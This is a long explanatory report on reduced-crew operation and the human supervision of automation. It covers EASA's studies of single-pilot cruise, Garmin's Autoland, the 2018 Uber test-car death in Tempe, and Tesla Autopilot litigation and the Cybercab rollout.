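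In one scenario a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Four pilots recalled the captain after the first or second call from the cabin, while five waited until a doctor demanded an immediate diversion. In the other scenario one hydraulic system failed, and a second failed as the captain returned. The lone pilots gave the mental demand of this scenario before the captain resumed duty a median rating of 7.9 out of 10. Two rated it 10 and two rated it zero.

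In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to be back on duty, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the choice. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that severe winds had closed the airport. Another pilot waited for the captain to take part and flew on towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

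The captains were supposed to just observe for the first 15 minutes after being called, in case they were still groggy, but most started helping sooner. Their help did no harm because they had not slept. A groggy captain might also step in early and be much less useful.

The researchers never ran the same emergencies with both pilots in the cockpit from the start, which is a serious gap in the experiment. Two pilots might have missed the closure of Lisbon too. The results are better evidence of how a lone pilot can go wrong than of how much flying alone increases the chance of error.

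In a smaller experiment, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, let the resting pilot actually sleep. They had hoped to recruit ten crews but got five. The crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, which was probably worse because they were not allowed coffee.

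For three crews, an engine caught fire about four minutes after the sleeping pilot woke. These crews took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose pilot had been awake for an hour after sleeping. The small difference is reassuring, although in one of the three crews the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague did both jobs.

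The final report concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two, though the researchers had not shown the idea to be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new equipment meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could judge only present cockpits and general descriptions of future ones. Because the manufacturers were asking for the change, it was reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

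### One pilot for the whole flight

Removing the second pilot would require much more of the aircraft. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US records from the 1980s in which a pilot became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. By the rule of three, the 51 recoveries show only, with 95% confidence, that a second pilot fails to recover the aircraft less than about 6% of the time, but the difference between the two groups is still large.

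Aviation doctors rely heavily on the copilot when they use the "1% rule" to decide who is healthy enough to fly for an airline. The rule allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, that is about one chance in a million per hour. The usual reasoning is that only about a tenth of a flight, mainly around take-off and landing, is critical, and that the other pilot will fail to take over safely in one critical case in a hundred. Multiplying the three figures gives about one accident in a billion hours.

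If the only pilot became incapacitated, the aircraft would crash unless something else landed it. To keep the risk of such a crash at one in a billion, that backup could fail no more than about once in a thousand uses.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself, including abandoning a take-off and choosing where to land. The pilot would mostly monitor it and occasionally face a sudden, difficult decision. Bainbridge thought people did this kind of job badly, and the single pilot would have to do it alone.

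A pilot on the ground could help, but would save labour only by covering several flights. The airline would then depend on a secure radio link and on someone who might have had nothing to do for hours.

### A longer wait for permission

In January 2025, before the final reports came out, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study ended in June, EASA said its rulemaking would concentrate on "smart cockpit" equipment for airliners that still have two pilots. Such equipment might reduce workload or detect a drowsy pilot. EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flying.

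This gate is sensible but incomplete. Two-pilot flights can show how often a drowsiness detector raises a false alarm, and the second pilot can report the cases it misses, but these flights can't show how well a pilot copes with two hours alone.

EASA also called single-pilot airline flights "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Airbus accepted the findings and said the foreseeable future meant having "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", wording that does not commit the company to two pilots.

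Pilot unions welcomed the delay without treating it as final. The European Cockpit Association called the report a "reality check", according to AFM.aero. The world pilots' federation, IFALPA, called the outcome "not a final verdict" in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In a paper to the UN's civil aviation agency, IFALPA argued that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. In the United States, ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warned that pressure for smaller crews had not ended. The unions are defending their members' jobs as well as passengers' safety, but the study supports their central point.

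### Garmin's emergency landing system

In small aircraft, automation can already replace a pilot in an emergency. Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system determines that the pilot can't fly. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway.

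Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025. McMillin reported in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with only two pilots aboard. The aircraft dated from 1984, and according to King Air Magazine, its owner had Autoland fitted in February 2025. The system activated by itself and landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver.

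Both pilots were conscious throughout. FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they had put on oxygen masks and chose to watch the system rather than disconnect it, because flying conditions were complex. The automated radio calls nevertheless reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The landing succeeded, and the system's error about the pilots was harmless because they could have taken control back.

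A backup like this does not need to be as reliable as a replacement for a copilot. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the likely alternative is a crash, so a system that worked nine times in ten would save many lives, provided it rarely interfered with a healthy pilot. In an airliner, the same system would replace a person who already handles such emergencies well. If it had to fail less than once in a thousand uses, confirming that from its record alone would take about 3,000 emergency landings without a failure, by the rule of three, and Garmin's system has made one. A regulator would have to rely mainly on the design and on tests, as with automatic landing in fog.

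### Who must be able to intervene

Some smart-cockpit equipment may use machine learning, which EASA treats separately from conventional automation. Its March 2024 guidance divides AI systems into three levels, each with two parts, according to how much authority the human keeps.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision |
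| 1B, assistance | Suggests decisions or actions | Accepts or rejects them |
| 2A, human-AI teaming | Carries out tasks as the human directs | Monitors and overrides at any time |
| 2B, human-AI teaming | Works towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what | Supervises, and overrides when necessary |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts by itself | Cannot override |

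The level determines what kind of person must be available. A program that suggests a diversion airport is at level 1 and needs an alert pilot who can recognise a bad suggestion. An AI system that took over after the pilot at the controls collapsed would have to work at level 3 for a while, because the other pilot, the only person able to override it, would be asleep or still groggy. Extended minimum-crew operations therefore need more autonomy than one might expect with two pilots on board.

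EASA's rules have not reached that point. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, designed to fit the EU's AI Act, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covered only levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one to apply the standards to particular fields, such as aircraft certification and airline operations.

### Savings against a second mind

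Supporters of smaller crews cite the cost and shortage of pilots. Yet the final report predicted no savings from one-pilot cruise under the existing limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines carry a third or fourth pilot on very long flights so that the others can rest. They would save money if regulators let two pilots work those flights alone, sleeping in turn.

Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that if a flight depended on the planned rest, waking a colleague could mean that the crew would run out of legal working hours and have to land short of the destination. This would create a new danger, because a pilot alone at the controls would have a strong reason to let the other sleep through an ambiguous problem.

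A better argument for flying with one pilot is that people make mistakes, and a second person doesn't always correct them. On Air France 447, the second copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend, but the aircraft still crashed. But the Lion Air crew that survived the MCAS fault had help from a third pilot in the spare seat, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. A second pilot is also some protection against a colleague who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard.

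Pilot fatigue is an argument both for and against leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* reports that 76.8% of respondents in a summer 2026 union survey of 7,200 European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower figure would be a reason not to leave a pilot alone. It would also be a reason to let pilots sleep properly, and one-pilot cruise would give them more chances to do so. Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether pilots would end up better rested.

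## The Uber test car in Tempe: the safety driver and the company

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually begin with a safety driver, who takes over if the software fails. In autumn 2017 Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Europe's aviation regulator still does not allow airlines to make the same change during cruise. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

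### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. It was night, but the road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

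| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
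| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to "unknown"; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path; a one-second delay before any braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
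| 0.02 | Automated driving disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the console 23 times in the previous three minutes. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads during the trip. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same street during the previous loop.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might have missed her at that moment, but the NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

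### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a goal typical of its class. It normally expected a vehicle, for example, to continue along its lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as a series of new objects, some standing still and others travelling along the next lane. Until a second and a half before impact, none of its predictions put her in the car's path.

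The software also did not, by default, predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It trained safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

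Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision required unusually hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. If, after one second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

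The braking limits probably mattered more than the delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. In police tests, the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard immediately would have brought it close to a stop by the time it reached her.

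Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

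Each of these decisions had a technical reason. Together they meant that in a sudden emergency the car depended on a safety driver it did not warn until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### From two safety drivers to one

Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road from the driver's seat while a second, in the passenger seat, recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. The change let the company run more test cars, but it left no one else in the car to watch the road or notice the driver using a phone. The driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

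Uber told its drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

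The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the risks of road testing. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed those risks.

### Testing as a form of deployment

Uber treated the Tempe programme as a stage of development, in which software is expected to fail. But Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and a test car was as dangerous to her as a commercial taxi with the same faults would have been. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and allowed them to drive at up to 45 mph, day or night. These limits were in effect an operating envelope, and Uber loosened the conditions for operating within it by removing the second employee. Uber made this change on its own authority, whereas an airline seeking a longer ETOPS limit needs a regulator's approval.

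The driving record could not have justified it. By the night of the crash, Uber's cars had travelled the loop about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full loop, they had driven about 560,000 miles, roughly one five-hundredth of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Minor crashes gave little warning either. Of the 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car.

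The law made the same distinction between testing and deployment. Arizona required a written safety statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car. A test car with a person inside had to meet only the rules for ordinary traffic. The state therefore accepted the safety driver's presence as enough protection, without asking how the company trained or supervised the driver. Uber broke no federal rule by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, because no rule required the car to have it.

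### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It then listed factors that contributed:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture
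- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

Visual Expert, a human-factors critique of the investigations, argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at supervising automation. That charge is too strong, because a distracted driver can be the immediate cause of a crash even when the distraction was predictable, and the NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. But the order of the list mattered outside the agency, because news reports of Vasquez's sentencing repeated that her inattention was the main cause.

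### The criminal case

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within about two weeks, on undisclosed terms, as Gazeta's *Uber fecha acordo com família de mulher morta por seu carro autônomo* reports. The criminal case took more than five years. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a letter returning the case that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, because the video of the collision probably did not show this accurately.

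After Uber was cleared, Maricopa County took the case back and in 2020 charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation, starting on 28 July. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

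### One job, or an impossible one

Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Much of the evidence supports Brady. Vasquez knew the phone rule. Her account began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car entered the public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why the show was started. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no activity.

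Her lawyers later said instead that she had been reading messages in an Uber program on a work phone on her knee, while the show only played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's messages had distracted her, which would make her conduct less frivolous, but she still wasn't watching the road.

The case against Uber is that it gave one person a task that Bainbridge and later researchers had shown people do badly, then hardly checked whether she was doing it. Seventy-three trips without disaster were likely to make her less careful. The 18 drivers already caught with phones had shown Uber that its rule was not enough. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. Uber benefited from a smaller crew, and when the arrangement failed, prosecutors had an individual to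 charge.

The case only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone. Vasquez had full control over whether she looked at a phone, and the law can reasonably punish a driver who chooses not to watch the road, but she had no control over the braking software, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to leave her alone in the car. Any of several company measures, including a second employee, an alarm that sounded when the driver looked away, or Volvo's braking system, might well have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez in the driver's seat. Replacing Vasquez with a colleague would have helped only if that colleague was watching the road, and Uber didn't know how many of its drivers were.

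The safety driver's guilt therefore doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility. Bad management is not always a crime, and Arizona prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons for clearing the company. But they didn't make their reasons public, so nobody outside their office can judge whether they weighed the company's decisions as carefully as the driver's. In the Air France 447 case, by contrast, the French appeal court gave its reasons for each fault it considered.

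### The halt and the return

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. California forced a similar step back on Cruise in 2023. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused their public-road tests after the Tempe crash. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off Vasquez.

Testing resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near the unit's headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two employees. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift at the wheel. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set which system's braking commands took priority. Uber had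 also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

Uber set up a separate safety department and expected its full safety management system to take until 2024. But in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The unit was also expensive to run, so the crash was at most part of the reason for the sale.

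Pennsylvania issued new guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A company that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph had to put a second employee in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. It also had to explain how it would deal with fatigue and inattention. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and by late 2019 all six used two people in each car.

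The NTSB asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require safety reports from every company testing on public roads and to check whether each had a plan for keeping its drivers attentive. The reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California with a safety driver. The NTSB also asked Arizona to review such plans before allowing tests. When the NTSB published its findings in November 2019, another company could still test in Arizona as Uber had, at 45 mph with a single driver whom nobody monitored.

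## Tesla Autopilot: drivers as supervisors

Tesla gave its customers a job similar to that of Uber's safety drivers, but Uber could train, film and dismiss its drivers. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly, which makes it a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019 a Florida driver dropped his phone and looked down for it while Autopilot was on. His Tesla Model S hit a parked car at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, two months after Tesla started a taxi service that was meant to operate without a driver, a jury held the company partly responsible for the crash.

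### How the car checked its driver

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the main pre-trial ruling in the Benavides case, describes Autopilot's two main features: a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. Each time a driver turned Autosteer on, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

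The car checked attention mainly through steering torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel, according to the defence law firm WSHB. A driver could pass this test while looking at a phone. If the driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive. In 2019 a driver could turn Autosteer back on by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive.

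Tesla set out Autopilot's operating limits in the owner's manual, which said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads and needed a fully attentive driver. The software still let drivers use Autosteer on two-lane country roads, though it capped the cruise control at 45 mph there. Tesla defended this by citing SAE guidance, under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features.

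Tesla supplied Autopilot directly to its customers, with no operating organisation in between. The owner supervised the system and also made most of the decisions that an airline makes for its pilots. The only training was a manual on the car's touchscreen.

Tesla could change Autopilot after selling a car, by sending new software over the air. It used these updates to introduce Full Self-Driving, a more capable Level 2 system that also handles city streets. In 2020 Tesla gave it to a small group of owners. It then admitted others whose driving earned a high enough safety score, and by the end of 2022 any North American customer who had paid for the feature could use it. The safety score measured how people drove by themselves, which is a different skill from supervising software.

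*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports that Full Self-Driving had covered more than a billion miles by about 2024, nearly four times the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But drivers were correcting the software throughout, so those miles measure how safe the software and its drivers are together, not how safe the software would be without a driver. The paper also describes a study of 26 safety drivers by Chu and others, in which drivers compensated for faulty software by braking or taking over early, which can make the software look more reliable than it is.

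### What owners believed and did

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving in 2023. According to a summary by Mukherjee and colleagues, participants found the hands-on-wheel check easy to defeat or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or did not understand its limits. Interviews can show how misuse happens but not how common it is.

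In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. This supports Tesla's view that most people understood the product, but in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of cars, 7% would be tens of thousands of drivers. The survey also measured only what people believed. Someone who knows that a car can't drive itself may still stop watching after a month without trouble, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

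### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. In that time he had 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart, and he often cleared them with the Park trick. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings.

The driver was on an unlit two-lane country road near his home in Key Largo. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the screen displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake, but Autosteer kept working. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

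The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. An attentive driver would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds and about 150 feet before impact, with only a visual alert. The Model S pushed the Tahoe into Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside it.

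McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at the sign was his job. But he also said he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision and to stop for a parked car.

### Design, warnings and Musk's promises

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. She let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

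The plaintiffs made three main criticisms of the design:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system. Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, worked only inside its envelope.
- The attention check was too weak, and a driver could clear a strikeout in moments.
- The car detected the obstacles but didn't brake or warn the driver.

Tesla responded that its automatic braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in this situation. This is a good answer to the third criticism, and the plaintiffs' experts would not say definitively that the emergency braking should have worked. But it answers the first two poorly, because Tesla could have prevented Autosteer from running on that road without a better sensor.

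The jury heard evidence of the misleading marketing even though the misrepresentation claim had failed. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would make the cars less safe by the following year at the latest, but he added that the cars would still need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months. Bloom thought the name "Autopilot" was itself "potentially confusing", according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. But the marketing's link to this crash was weak. McGee said Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, and nobody showed that he had seen the video, though he had probably watched others in which people drove with their hands off the wheel.

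Tesla argued more broadly that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called him "reckless in the extreme" and argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also warned that manufacturers would stop adding safety features if they had to pay for crashes caused by such drivers. Such features may embolden a few people while protecting many more.

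This argument is stronger for some features than for others. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cicchino in which automatic emergency braking combined with collision warnings reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 56%. Emergency braking acts only when a driver has made a mistake, while Autosteer takes over part of the driving, which gives the driver a reason to pay less attention. Evidence for features like emergency braking is therefore weak evidence for features like Autosteer.

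It is hard to know whether a better design would have changed what McGee did. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that any claim about what he would have done without it would be speculation. But under Florida law, Tesla could be liable without being the only cause, and the plaintiffs argued that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. The strikeouts are the best evidence on whether the design mattered. Tesla's system had recorded McGee ignoring its warnings 23 times and kept letting him start again. Cummings thought that the stricter rules Tesla introduced in 2023 would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot by the day of the crash. He might still have reached for the phone, but he would have known that the car was not steering itself.

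### A third of the fault, most of the bill

The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's bill to about $243 million, although it could have settled the case for $60 million (Electrek, 2026).

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce backed the company in July, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability encourages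 companies to make safer products. On 9 November Tesla was still pressing the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026).

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. Early in 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled them out in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, on a record that Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also argues that state law caps any punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, or about $128 million, and it wants that share reduced to $23 million. Tesla could therefore end up paying anything from nothing to the full $243 million.

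Tesla had won an earlier trial in California in 2023. The driver, Micah Lee, died when his Tesla crashed, and his two surviving passengers sued. Tesla argued that he had been drinking and that no evidence showed he had turned Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023). The jury found for Tesla on its fourth day of deliberations. In the Florida case, both sides agreed that at least part of Autopilot was running, and the victims were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on it. The two verdicts are therefore compatible, but they don't establish how juries will decide future cases.

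McGee shared the legal blame with Tesla more evenly than the safety driver in Tempe did with Uber. One reason is that a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant it tries is guilty.

### The 2023 recall

American safety officials had criticised Autopilot long before the verdict. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 cars restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention. It sent these recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. The NTSB cannot force manufacturers to act, and Tesla contends that NHTSA, which can order recalls, rejected the recommendations.

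NHTSA later did its own investigation of Autopilot crashes and concluded that drivers had not been sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them attentive. In many crashes, the driver braked or steered late or not at all. NHTSA described a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning the system did a lot of the driving but did little to make sure the driver was watching. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", since competitors used more cautious words such as "assist".

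In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update that made attention checks stricter and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, and noted 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Those crashes show that the problem persisted, but judging whether the update had reduced it would require knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

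Full Self-Driving has led to further investigations. The Associated Press (2026) reported in September that one federal investigation concerned crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Another covered dozens of incidents in which cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. A third was examining why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

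### From supervised cars to robotaxis

In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by 2020. The service began in June 2025, with Model Y cars in Austin, Texas. Videos soon showed some of them braking suddenly or driving down the wrong side of the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. By November 2026 Tesla ran the service without safety monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but kept monitors in the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area.

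Tesla's first safety report on the service shows that the cars had driven 608,130 miles in Dallas without a monitor by 18 October, more than in any other city except Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). At the rates Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, about 0.5 reported injuries and fewer than 0.01 deaths would be expected over that distance. Even a record with no deaths or injuries would therefore provide almost no evidence about the cars' death rate and little about their injury rate.

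The Cybercab, a two-seater that entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not take over even in an emergency. Texas had 45 Cybercabs registered at launch and 773 on 17 November, though a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla opened the service in Dallas on 19 November.

Federal data published on 16 November listed eight Cybercab crashes (Soha, 2026). Four involved driverless cars moving at less than 5 mph, and nobody was hurt. The other four involved test versions with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software or the driver made the mistake.

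### Certifying a car without a brake pedal

In the United States, NHTSA writes the vehicle safety standards and the manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. No federal official has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA checks afterwards, and the law bars a manufacturer from certifying a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading.

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab complied with federal safety standards. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA then sent Tesla 21 questions that it had to answer under oath. Failure to answer fully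 could cost Tesla up to about $139 million.

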